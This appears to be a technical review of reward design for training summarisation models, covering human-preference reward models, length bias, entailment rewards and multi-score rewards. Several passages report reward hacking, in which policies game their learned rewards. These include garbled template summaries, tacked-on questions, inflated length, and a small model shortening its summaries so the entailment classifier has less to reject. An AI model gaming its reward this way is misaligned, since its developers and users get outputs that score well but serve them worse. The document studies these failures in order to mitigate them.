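If A's reward is higher by 1, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. For the four-to-three vote, the best-fitting difference is ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

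PPO then trained the summariser on this reward minus a KL penalty, with β = 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues give the optimal policy for such a reward, which multiplies each summary's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. At this β, a difference of 0.29 in reward multiplies the odds of the preferred summary by about 315. Real training stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction, so the summariser can end up nearly always making a choice on which people were almost evenly split.

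The results were much better than in 2019. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (internal weights) to the references 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only imitated references reached 43%. Labellers also scored summaries on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Models trained on human choices beat the imitation-trained ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter model received the top overall score 45% of the time, and the references 23%.

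Copying does not explain the gain this time. For the larger model, a measure of the word pairs shared by the summary and the post fell from 48.9% after imitation to 46.0% after training on human choices. For the smaller model, it rose from 49.0% to 53.3%, which is still far from wholesale copying.

### Optimising the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy could raise the predicted reward before its summaries got worse. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

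A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, the predicted reward kept rising but the labellers' preference for the summaries fell, and eventually a higher predicted reward meant a worse summary. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* adds that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones.

The paper prints samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended by begging for help. Its summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and an employee used nearly the same template, in which someone stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise. The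 samples were long and badly spelled, but still gave the rough gist. No labeller had judged text like this, so the comparisons had not trained the reward model to score it low.

The researchers also tested ROUGE, which measures word overlap, as a target. They sampled many summaries of each post from the imitation-trained model and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked with fewer samples and at a much lower level when they used ROUGE as the score than when they used the reward models. ROUGE also stopped predicting labellers' preferences when the summaries improved. The summary that labellers preferred had the higher ROUGE score in about 57% of comparisons between outputs of the imitation-trained models, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, between outputs of the model trained on human choices.

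The reward models had other weaknesses that training could exploit. Many posts in the dataset are requests for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where such a question is out of place, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary raised the smaller reward model's score about 66% of the time and the larger one's about 25% of the time.

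### How much of the gain was length

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI the models adapted until their summaries reached the maximum length allowed. The developers' hand-set limit therefore determined the final length, rather than a balance within the reward.

To estimate how much of the preference was due to length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the preference for its summaries over the references from 70% to 65%. Length therefore explained about a quarter of the model's advantage over an even split, and about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained model of the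 same size.

This correction may remove some real quality along with the bias, since coverage, which benefits from length, improved most. The labellers' instructions ranked conciseness fifth out of six, so the longer summaries came partly from a real conflict between coverage and brevity, which the labellers had settled in favour of coverage.

The reward model favoured longer summaries somewhat more than the labellers did. Between two summaries by the same 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model, labellers preferred the longer one 57% of the time and the larger reward model 60%. The difference was bigger in a test where people improved existing summaries, and then other people and the reward model compared the versions. When the improvement made the summary longer, both preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version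 76% of the time and the reward model only 66% (63% in the paper's main text). The reward model was a flawed proxy for human preference because it had learned to undervalue good cuts.

### How a preference for length enters a reward model

Length matters in the same way outside summarisation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three sets of preferences, covering answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). Outputs grew longer on all three. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped outputs of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also trained policies without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on how close the output was to a target length.

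| Data | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the starting model, and the length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT outputs had the same length before and after training. A run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, gave 15%.

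Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may be biased towards long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, though, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the untrained WebGPT model gave longer answers than the length-only reward did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive filler, pushed the length-only policy towards more descriptive answers.

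The bias starts with a small imbalance in the data. The preferred output was the longer one in 56% of pairs for WebGPT, 60% for Stack and 63% for RLCD. By the formula above, a reward model whose only input was which of two outputs was longer would fit the WebGPT data best by giving the longer one an extra reward of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. That is a weak preference, but a policy can earn the extra reward on every prompt by writing more, whereas improving the content requires different work each time.

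Real reward models have access to much more than length, but their scores still depended heavily on it. Among several outputs for the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the models learning to favour length from a few easy examples and then applying that rule to hard ones. For most pairs, the reward model never became confident about which output was better. The pairs it did learn with confidence were mostly ones in which the longer output was preferred, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter one was preferred.

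Results were mixed when the data was balanced so that long and short outputs won equally often. For Stack, balancing removed the correlation with length. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary trained policy 57% of the time. For WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. For RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. When a length penalty was subtracted from the reward instead, training failed on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened the outputs, but they lost to the ordinary policy's.

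### Learning length in order to discard it

*ODIN* (2024) takes length out of the reward model itself. The model has two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of their scores has to predict which answer people chose, and an additional loss separates them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

L is the number of tokens in the answer, $r^Q$ and $r^L$ are the quality and length scores, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of examples. The loss is lowest when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. A further term keeps the two heads from using the same features. The length head captures the part of people's choices that length can explain. The developers then discard this head and train the policy on the quality score alone, which is equivalent to a weighted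 sum with zero weight on length.

In conversations where people had chosen the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the quality score had almost no correlation with length (−0.03). It predicted people's choices with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Because a judge might also favour length, the developers compared policies that wrote answers of similar length. The policies trained with the quality score won more often, both with GPT-4 as judge and with eight students. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token from an ordinary reward also helped, but less.

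Some bias towards longer answers remained. When people had chosen the longer answer, the quality score matched their choice 82% of the time. When they had chosen the shorter one, it matched only 45% of the time, up from 39% for the ordinary model. These figures imply that it favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. The bias may have remained because the training loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts. That correlation can be zero even when the score favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

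Making a reward less sensitive to length can also make it worse at recognising when people want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Bu and colleagues that data balancing and two-headed reward models both weakened the link between reward and length. However, both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to prefer the longer answer.

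### Length bias in current reward models

Recent reward models still have a length bias, but it doesn't always favour long text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking. Each school maths problem in the test came with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model without length bias should prefer the short and wordy correct answers over the wrong one equally often.

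None of the five did. The oldest often preferred the wordy correct answer but did no better than chance with the short one, so it was probably rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected. A summariser trained with such a model might learn to leave out content that readers need.

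Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple fix. They averaged the reward model's internal activity over wordy answers and over short ones, took the difference as the direction that represents wordiness, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap in both the old and the new models without lowering accuracy on short answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages as shortcuts alongside length.

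The preference for longer answers may be only partly a bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. That may be a good reason to prefer them from a chatbot, but a summary has to leave out most of the information, so the same preference does more harm in summarisation.

### One judgement or several scores

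The best argument for a single human judgement is that people can make the trade-off differently for each text. An omission may not matter in a summary of one post but ruin the summary of another, and fixed weights cannot express that difference. A reward model can also learn to prefer the medium-length summary in the earlier example, which no weighted sum of relevance and brevity would select, and it can learn to reward qualities that nobody thought to score. The gains of Stiennon and colleagues on all four of their rating scales are good evidence that this can work when the labels are good.

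The drawback is that developers cannot see or change how much weight the reward model gives each quality. Ziegler and colleagues had asked for accuracy and got copying, which they could not tell from the reward and had to find by examining the summaries. If users want shorter summaries, or fewer errors even if that means less coverage, the developers need new comparisons, a new reward model and another training run. For Stiennon and colleagues, the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

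Summaries can still grow longer when the reward uses separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for an answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Scores for including required content rose with length, while scores for avoiding faults had almost no relation to it. The study did not establish that the rubric caused the growth, but *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that criteria for including content carried 90% of the weight in rubric-based training, a weighting that developers can change.

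As a middle course, Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, instead of choosing the best one. Two labellers who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real. Stiennon and colleagues collected separate ratings for accuracy and coverage, but used them only to evaluate the finished summarisers. They trained the summarisers only on labellers' overall choices, so they had no direct way to train for greater accuracy. Later researchers directly rewarded summaries that were entailed by the source, and compared them with summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model.

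## Rewarding entailment: faithfulness against detail and overlap

Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward (2018) checked each summary against a human-written reference. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) checked it against the source instead, so their reinforcement learning needs no references. They took their entailment classifier from *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic faithfulness scores. The classifier is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, and was trained on a general collection of premises and hypotheses, not summaries. Their largest summariser was also an 11-billion-parameter T5.

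The main dataset was XSum, which contains about 200,000 BBC news articles. The opening sentence of each article serves as the reference summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add facts that the source doesn't support.

### One score and a starting model

For a complete summary, the reward is:

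$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{summary})}{\pi_\theta(\text{summary})}$$

The first term is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. The second is the usual KL penalty, with α setting how closely the policy must stay to the starting model. The formula doesn't measure relevance, coherence or length, so these have to come from the starting model, which had learned to imitate XSum's references.

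The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive when the classifier rates a summary as badly unsupported. Raising the probability of entailment from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11.

The effect of the dial follows from Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also derive. In its factor $e^{r/\beta}$, β is now α/(1 − α) and r is a logarithm, so the exponential turns into a power:

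$$\pi^*(\text{summary}) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(\text{summary}) \times P(\text{entailed})^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

At α = 0.5 the power is 1, so the best policy is equivalent to drawing summaries from the starting model and keeping each one with a probability equal to its entailment score. At α = 0.2 that probability is the score to the fourth power, and at α = 0.1 it is the score to the ninth power.

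Suppose the starting model is ten times as likely to write "The council will close the library to save £2 million" as the same sentence without the sum, which the article never gives. Suppose also that the classifier gives the longer sentence an entailment probability of 0.5 and the shorter one 0.9. At α = 0.2, the two sentences become about equally likely. At α = 0.1, the shorter one becomes about twenty times as likely as the longer. Real training only approaches this optimum, but a fairly small change in α can determine whether the summary keeps a doubtful detail.

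Choosing even this one weight took a lot of computation. Roit and colleagues tried eight values of α, from 0.1 to 0.8, each at three sampling temperatures. Each of these 24 runs of the largest model took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's specialised AI chips.

### Results on BBC news

Roit and colleagues reported two settings in detail. Trained raters also answered yes-or-no questions about summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary. The questions asked whether the article supported everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captured the main idea (salience), and whether it avoided details beyond the key information (conciseness). The first three columns of figures come from automatic measures on the whole test set, and the last three come from the raters.

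| Summariser | Entailed | ROUGE-L | Tokens | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | **37.6** | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5% | 36.2 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 37.3 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | **94.7%** | 34.8 | 17.7 | **56.6%** | **78.0%** | **61.0%** |
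| XSum references | – | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The filtered model was trained to imitate only the references that the classifier accepted. It used the same classifier as the reward-trained models but gained much less from it. One likely reason is that filtering only removes bad human-written references, while the reward also corrects errors in the model's own summaries.

Raters found nearly all the summaries comprehensible, including 98.7% of those at α = 0.1, so the KL term preserved readability. The published margins of error, about five or six percentage points, are too narrow because they were calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. But the gains at α = 0.1 are much larger than these margins.

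ROUGE-L ranked these four summarisers almost in the reverse of the raters' order, with the most faithful, salient and concise model scoring lowest. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference summaries, and raters found only 23.6% of those fully supported, a smaller share than for any of the models. A summariser that stops inventing facts also stops matching the unsupported facts in the references. The drop of 2.8 points therefore came from a faulty proxy and doesn't show that the summaries got worse. Adding ROUGE to the entailment reward on this dataset would have rewarded the policy for putting some of the errors back.

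The entailment classifier was also a faulty proxy, because it accepted far more summaries than raters did. At α = 0.1, it accepted 94.7% of summaries, while the raters accepted 56.6%. It had accepted about 60% of the training references, though raters found fewer than a quarter of the dataset's references supported.

Even so, the classifier was useful for training. Its acceptance rate was 31 percentage points higher for the model at α = 0.1 than for the imitation-trained model, and the raters' was 29 points higher. But the classifier was too lenient throughout. After this improvement, it rejected only 5% of summaries while raters still rejected 43%, so more training on the same reward could do little about the errors it did not detect.

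Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries from this model that most raters found unsupported. In 28 of them, the error was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts learned in training as well as on the article.

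Tests of the classifier had already shown this kind of weakness. *TRUE* reports scores of 77.9 and 83.8 on two sets of human-labelled XSum summaries, where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfectly separating supported summaries from unsupported ones. The best automatic measures sometimes missed subtle changes. In one example, the source reported claims that a French politician's wife "was paid for fake work", but the summary reported claims that she "worked illegally".

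Training on realistic errors helps, though unevenly. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used a much larger language model to label 1.4 million model-written summaries. Adding these to a classifier's training data, without changing its size, raised its average score on five sets of summaries from 82.7 to 87.8. The score on one XSum set rose from 83.8 to 89.4, but on the other it rose only from 77.9 to 78.1.

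Another remedy is to require several weak measures to agree. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) applies this to pairs of similarly worded summaries written by the summariser. One automatic measure compared each summary's meaning with the source, and another tested entailment. The researchers kept a pair only if both measures preferred the same summary, then trained the model to make that summary more probable. This rule needs no weights to combine the measures, and two different measures are less likely than one to miss an error. But it discards every pair on which the measures disagree, and these may include the subtle errors that the model most needs to learn from. The paper reports gains in faithfulness for models of 406 million to 7 billion parameters.

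### Details that disappeared

At α = 0.1, the summaries were 18% shorter than the imitation-trained model's. To see what was changing, Roit and colleagues tracked the summaries of 200 articles through training at α = 0.2. They selected 60 for which the classifier's verdict changed between two saved versions of the model, mostly from unsupported to supported.

In 27 of the 60 summaries, the newer version had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a cause. In 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". In 16 it had changed the main claim, and in 8 it had swapped one person or thing for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

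Dropping a detail or making it vaguer reduces the risk of error but can also remove correct information. In one summary, two people were arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park. The next version left out the suspected offence and changed the boy's age from three to four, so it is unclear which change led the classifier to accept it.

This looks like a real conflict between faithfulness and detail, because each additional fact is another chance for the model to be wrong. The human ratings don't measure how much readers lost as a result. A summary could pass the salience question just by stating the main idea, the conciseness question counted additional detail as a fault, and no question covered whether a useful fact was missing. The gain in salience is good evidence that the summaries kept to the point, but a reader who also wanted the place and cause might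 have rated some of them lower.

### Sampling temperature and model size

The two reported settings differ in sampling temperature as well as α. The temperature was 1 at α = 0.1 and 0.3 at α = 0.2. At a temperature of 1, a model draws words according to its own probabilities, and at lower values it favours the most probable ones more strongly. Part of the difference between the two rows of the table may therefore come from temperature.

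Roit and colleagues also varied α and the temperature separately. A lower α raised entailment, lowered ROUGE, shortened the summaries and increased the share of words taken from the article. A higher temperature also raised entailment and lowered ROUGE. They suspect that more varied samples let the policy explore summaries less like the references.

Reinforcement learning also made the finished model easier to use. An imitation-trained summariser usually needs beam search, which builds several candidate texts at once and picks the most probable. Ye and colleagues report that on XSum, BART, an older summariser, scored 61.9 on an automatic measure of faithfulness with beam search and 19.2 with random sampling. Roit and colleagues found simple sampling sufficient for their reward-trained models.

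Model size had a larger effect. With the same settings, policies of 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries at roughly the original length, but a policy of 220 million parameters cut its summaries to half the length of the references while its entailment rate rose. This is reward hacking, since a very short summary contains little that the classifier could reject.

Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons. A larger policy may be better able to satisfy both parts of the reward. A larger starting model may also give vague or uninformative summaries a lower probability, so that the KL term penalises them more. The policy and the starting model were always the same size, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. In either case, the effect of α depended on model size, and a value that preserved summary length in a large model did not in a small one.

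### Entailment against human preference

On Reddit posts, Roit and colleagues compared their method with published summaries from a 6-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences. They used both the entailment classifier and Q², which generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source and checks whether the answers match.

| Summariser | Entailed | Q² | ROUGE-L | Tokens |
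|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.1% | 74.3 | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | **99.4%** | **77.6** | 29.1 | 26.6 |
| Human preference reward | 94.6% | 74.2 | 25.5 | 37.1 |

On Reddit, the entailment reward barely lowered ROUGE, while on XSum it lowered ROUGE by 2.8 points at the same α. The imitation-trained model's Reddit summaries were already 94% entailed, so training had few unsupported details to remove. This supports the view that XSum's references caused the loss of overlap there.

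The two rewards had opposite effects on length. Labellers had tended to prefer longer summaries, while the entailment reward slightly favoured shorter ones, and the trained models' summaries differed in length by more than ten tokens. This difference makes their entailment rates hard to compare. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports that faithfulness tends to fall as summaries get longer, and that very short summaries can score well while containing too little information.

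If every token carries the same risk of error, shortening the human-preference summaries from 37.1 to 26.6 tokens would raise their entailment rate from 94.6% to about 96%. This rough correction still leaves them below the entailment-trained model's 99.4%, but that model had the advantage of being tested with the same classifier used to train it. On Q², its lead was 3.4 points.

Roit and colleagues also tested the Reddit-trained models on CNN/DailyMail news articles. The entailment-trained model again led, with 95.0% entailed against 91.5%, but its lead on Q² shrank to 0.7 points. Nobody asked people to choose between the two models' summaries. The model that wrote longer summaries had been trained on a preference for coverage, so these figures don't show which model a reader would find more useful.

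### Is the gain more than copying?

A summariser can become more faithful by copying more of the article, without getting better at paraphrasing. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing a system's faithfulness with that of an ordinary summariser that copies equally often. They call the difference effective faithfulness.

To build the comparison, they sorted the training examples by coverage, the share of a reference summary's words that come from its source, and divided them into four groups. They trained a separate BART model on each group without doing anything else to improve faithfulness. Three crowd workers then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the four models gave these points:

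| Training group | Coverage of model's summaries | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Joining the points gives a trade-off curve. A method passes the test if its result lies above the curve, and fails if copying alone would have done as well. Loss Truncation, which drops training examples that the model finds hard to predict, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%. But it also raised coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%, and at that coverage the curve gives a faithfulness of about 87.8%, so the gain disappears when the method is compared with a model that copies equally often. A method that trained only on words an automatic checker considered supported also fell below the curve on Gigaword, though it passed on a set of how-to articles from Wikihow.

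Ladhak and colleagues did improve on the curve by generating a summary with each of the four models and training a selector to pick the least copied one that it classified as faithful. On Gigaword, its choices were 84.2% faithful at a coverage of 64.6%, compared with about 81.7% on the curve. When they used the human judgements to choose instead, faithfulness reached 98% at a similar coverage. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they used the same ratings to choose the summaries and to score them. But it suggests that the models could often write a faithful summary in new words, and that recognising it was harder than writing it.

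*BLooP* (2026) describes a method that accepts more copying in exchange for making a language model's summaries more faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, the model produced 2.0% of the words that appeared in the reference summaries but not in the articles, down from 4.0%. Human evaluation found no loss of readability.

Roit and colleagues' results need the same test, because their summaries also came to share more wording with the source. On XSum, coverage rose from 68.9% to 72.1% at α = 0.2 and to 75.0% at α = 0.1. Density, which gives more weight to long copied passages, rose from 0.79 to 0.91 and 0.98 respectively. These densities are low, so the policy had not learned to copy whole sentences, which can happen under a faithfulness reward.

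Ladhak and colleagues drew no curve for XSum, because so many of its references contain unsupported facts, but their other curves give a rough idea of how faithfulness rises with coverage. Across the whole Gigaword curve, a 6.1-point rise in coverage corresponds to a rise of about 3 points in faithfulness. On the much steeper Wikihow curve, it corresponds to about 16 points. Raters' attribution scores for Roit and colleagues' model rose by 29 points.

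Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how copying affects factuality on XSum in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took one trained BART model and varied how much it copied by rewarding or penalising copied passages as it wrote. Raising density by a quarter, from 2.4 to 3.0, increased the share of summaries that people judged factual from 45.3% to 51.7%. Raising it further to 5.8 added only about two more points. Roit and colleagues' density also rose by about a quarter, but their gain in faithfulness was more than four times as large. The two groups measured density and faithfulness differently, so only the sizes of the changes are comparable, and only roughly.

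The word counts also suggest that copying was not the main cause. Multiplying average length by average coverage gives about 15 words from the article and 6.7 other words in an imitation-trained summary, compared with about 13.3 and 4.4 at α = 0.1. The policy used fewer words from the article, but coverage rose because it dropped a larger share of the other words.

Ladhak and colleagues' test does not control for length, and the summaries also became shorter. If every token carried the same risk of error, cutting the summaries from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens would have raised attribution from 27.3% to about 35%. Most of the remaining gain probably came from the policy selectively dropping details or making them vaguer, and from leaving out facts that it had learned to invent from XSum's references. Dreyer and colleagues' results also point to the training data. They adjusted two BART models to copy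 equally often and estimated that the one trained on CNN/DailyMail was factual 84.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the one trained on XSum.

Even a summary copied entirely from its source can be unfaithful. For *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), people checked 1,600 summaries made only of sentences or parts of sentences from news articles. They found at least one misleading feature in 30.3% of them. One summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit of Everest.

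That summary is false as a whole, so an entailment classifier could in principle reject it. But most of the problems were different, such as a "he" with no earlier mention of the person or a "but" with nothing before it. Zhang and colleagues count such summaries as entailed by the article even though a reader may misunderstand them. An entailment reward does not train a policy to fix these problems, so a developer who wants readable and coherent summaries has to rely on the starting model or add other scores to the reward.

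## Adding four quality scores: a summariser that lost its fluency

An entailment reward does not directly reward coherence or fluency, so these depend on the starting model. In *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) rewarded both directly by training on all four UniEval scores: coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance. When they added the four scores into one reward, fluency fell from 0.864 to 0.465, while the other three scores rose.

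The summariser was BART-large, which has 406 million parameters, and the texts came from BillSum, a collection of US bills with reference summaries. The model first learned to imitate the references, and PPO then trained it on 10,000 bills. UniEval can only score a finished summary, so the quality reward arrived at the last token, while the KL penalty applied at every token. Ryu and colleagues also tried three other ways of combining the scores, with these results:

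| Training | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Sum of the four rewards | **0.922** | **0.931** | 0.465 | **0.916** | 0.809 |
| Sum of the four losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Lowest score only | 0.899 | 0.894 | **0.882** | 0.869 | **0.886** |
| Gradient projection | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | **0.886** |

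### How far the sum explains the failure

A sum sets no minimum for any single score. Suppose one summary scores 0.95 each on coherence, faithfulness and relevance but 0.60 on fluency, and another scores 0.86 each on coherence and faithfulness, 0.85 on fluency and 0.84 on relevance. The totals are 3.45 and 3.41, so training on the sum favours the less fluent summary.

Adding the scores allowed BART-large to trade fluency for the other three qualities, but this does not fully explain the result. Reinforcement learning was meant to raise the total, and it lowered it, at least on the test bills. The three gains add up to 0.177, but fluency fell by 0.399, so the total fell from 3.456 to 3.234.

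Ryu and colleagues argue that adding the scores together made the strong qualities stronger and the weak ones weaker. But relevance started lowest and rose the most, and fluency, which fell, started level with faithfulness. The fall in the total score fits better with their warning that a language model can easily diverge in this kind of training and that the value model may fail to converge.

The strength of the KL penalty may also have mattered. In the summed-loss version, the program computes a separate PPO loss for each score and adds the four losses. Each score carries its own KL charge in the published algorithm for separate losses, so the two versions pursue different totals:

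$$\text{summed rewards:}\quad r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{start}}}$$

$$\text{summed losses:}\quad r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4-4\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{start}}}$$

Apart from clipping, PPO's update is proportional to the advantage, so adding the losses has nearly the same effect as adding the rewards and all four KL penalties. Ryu and colleagues do not report the KL coefficient, β. If they used the same value throughout, the failed run, which summed the rewards, had only a quarter of the usual penalty relative to its quality scores. By Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy, a quality difference that multiplies a summary's odds by 10 under summed losses would then multiply them by 10,000 under summed rewards.

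The KL penalty normally helps protect grammar. The summed-loss run also added the scores, and it raised all four, so addition alone cannot have caused the collapse. Training on the average of the four scores with the same β would have tested this explanation, but Ryu and colleagues report no such run.

Despite its loss of fluency, the summed-reward run scored highest of the five runs on two other automatic measures, QuestEval (0.448) and BERTScore (0.929). Without a separate fluency score, it would have looked like the best summariser. QuestEval checks whether the document answers questions generated from the summary and whether the summary answers questions generated from the document, then combines the two results.

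No one rated this run's summaries, and the paper prints none of them, so it is unclear what the bad sentences looked like. UniEval scores the fluency of each sentence and averages the scores, so one badly broken sentence in a two-sentence summary can cut the summary's score roughly in half.

### Rewarding only the lowest score

The simpler of the two remedies changes only how the program turns UniEval's four scores for a summary into a reward. It uses the lowest score, minus the KL penalty. Of the two invented summaries above, the less fluent one now earns 0.60 and the balanced one 0.84.

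This is Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights and a best attainable score of 1 for each quality. It applies to each summary separately, so a fluent summary of one bill cannot make up for a garbled summary of another, which suits someone who reads only one summary.

The drawback is that the reward ignores the other three scores. If the balanced summary's coherence rose from 0.86 to 0.95, its reward would stay at 0.84. Ryu and colleagues argue that the scores need no rescaling because the same evaluator produces them all, but their typical levels can still differ. On CNN/DailyMail, the smaller BART-base started with average scores of 0.963 for coherence and 0.702 for relevance, so its reward must often have been the relevance score. Yet its fluency rose by 0.044 and its relevance by only 0.032. Fluency may have been the lowest score for some summaries, or the two scores may have risen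 together.

### Removing the part of a gradient that opposes another

The other remedy changes the update to the model's weights and keeps the scores as they are. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to those weights raises a score fastest. Each of the four scores has its own gradient, and a step that raises one score may lower another. Ryu and colleagues used PCGrad, a method that *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced for training one network on several tasks.

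PCGrad first multiplies two gradients together as a dot product. If the result is zero or positive, it leaves them unchanged. If the result is negative, the gradients conflict, and PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other:

$$g_p \leftarrow g_p - \frac{g_p\cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q\rVert^2}\,g_q$$

Suppose a model has only two internal weights, the relevance gradient is (3, 0) and the fluency gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. The projections are:

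$$\text{relevance:}\quad (3,0)-\frac{-3}{2}(-1,1)=(1.5,\,1.5)$$

$$\text{fluency:}\quad (-1,1)-\frac{-3}{9}(3,0)=(0,\,1)$$

A small step changes a score in proportion to the dot product of the step and that score's original gradient. The plain sum of the original gradients is (2, 1), which changes relevance by 6 and fluency by −1. The sum of the projected gradients is (1.5, 2.5), which changes relevance by 4.5 and fluency by 1. With projection, relevance improves less, but fluency improves instead of getting worse.

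This method cannot remove a real conflict between qualities, although Ryu and colleagues proposed it to overcome inherent trade-offs. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces both to zero and training stops at a point where no small step improves both scores. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a suitably small step size, PCGrad ends either at such a point or at the minimum of the summed loss. Projection can therefore change the path training takes and sometimes where it stops, but it does not move the Pareto front outward.

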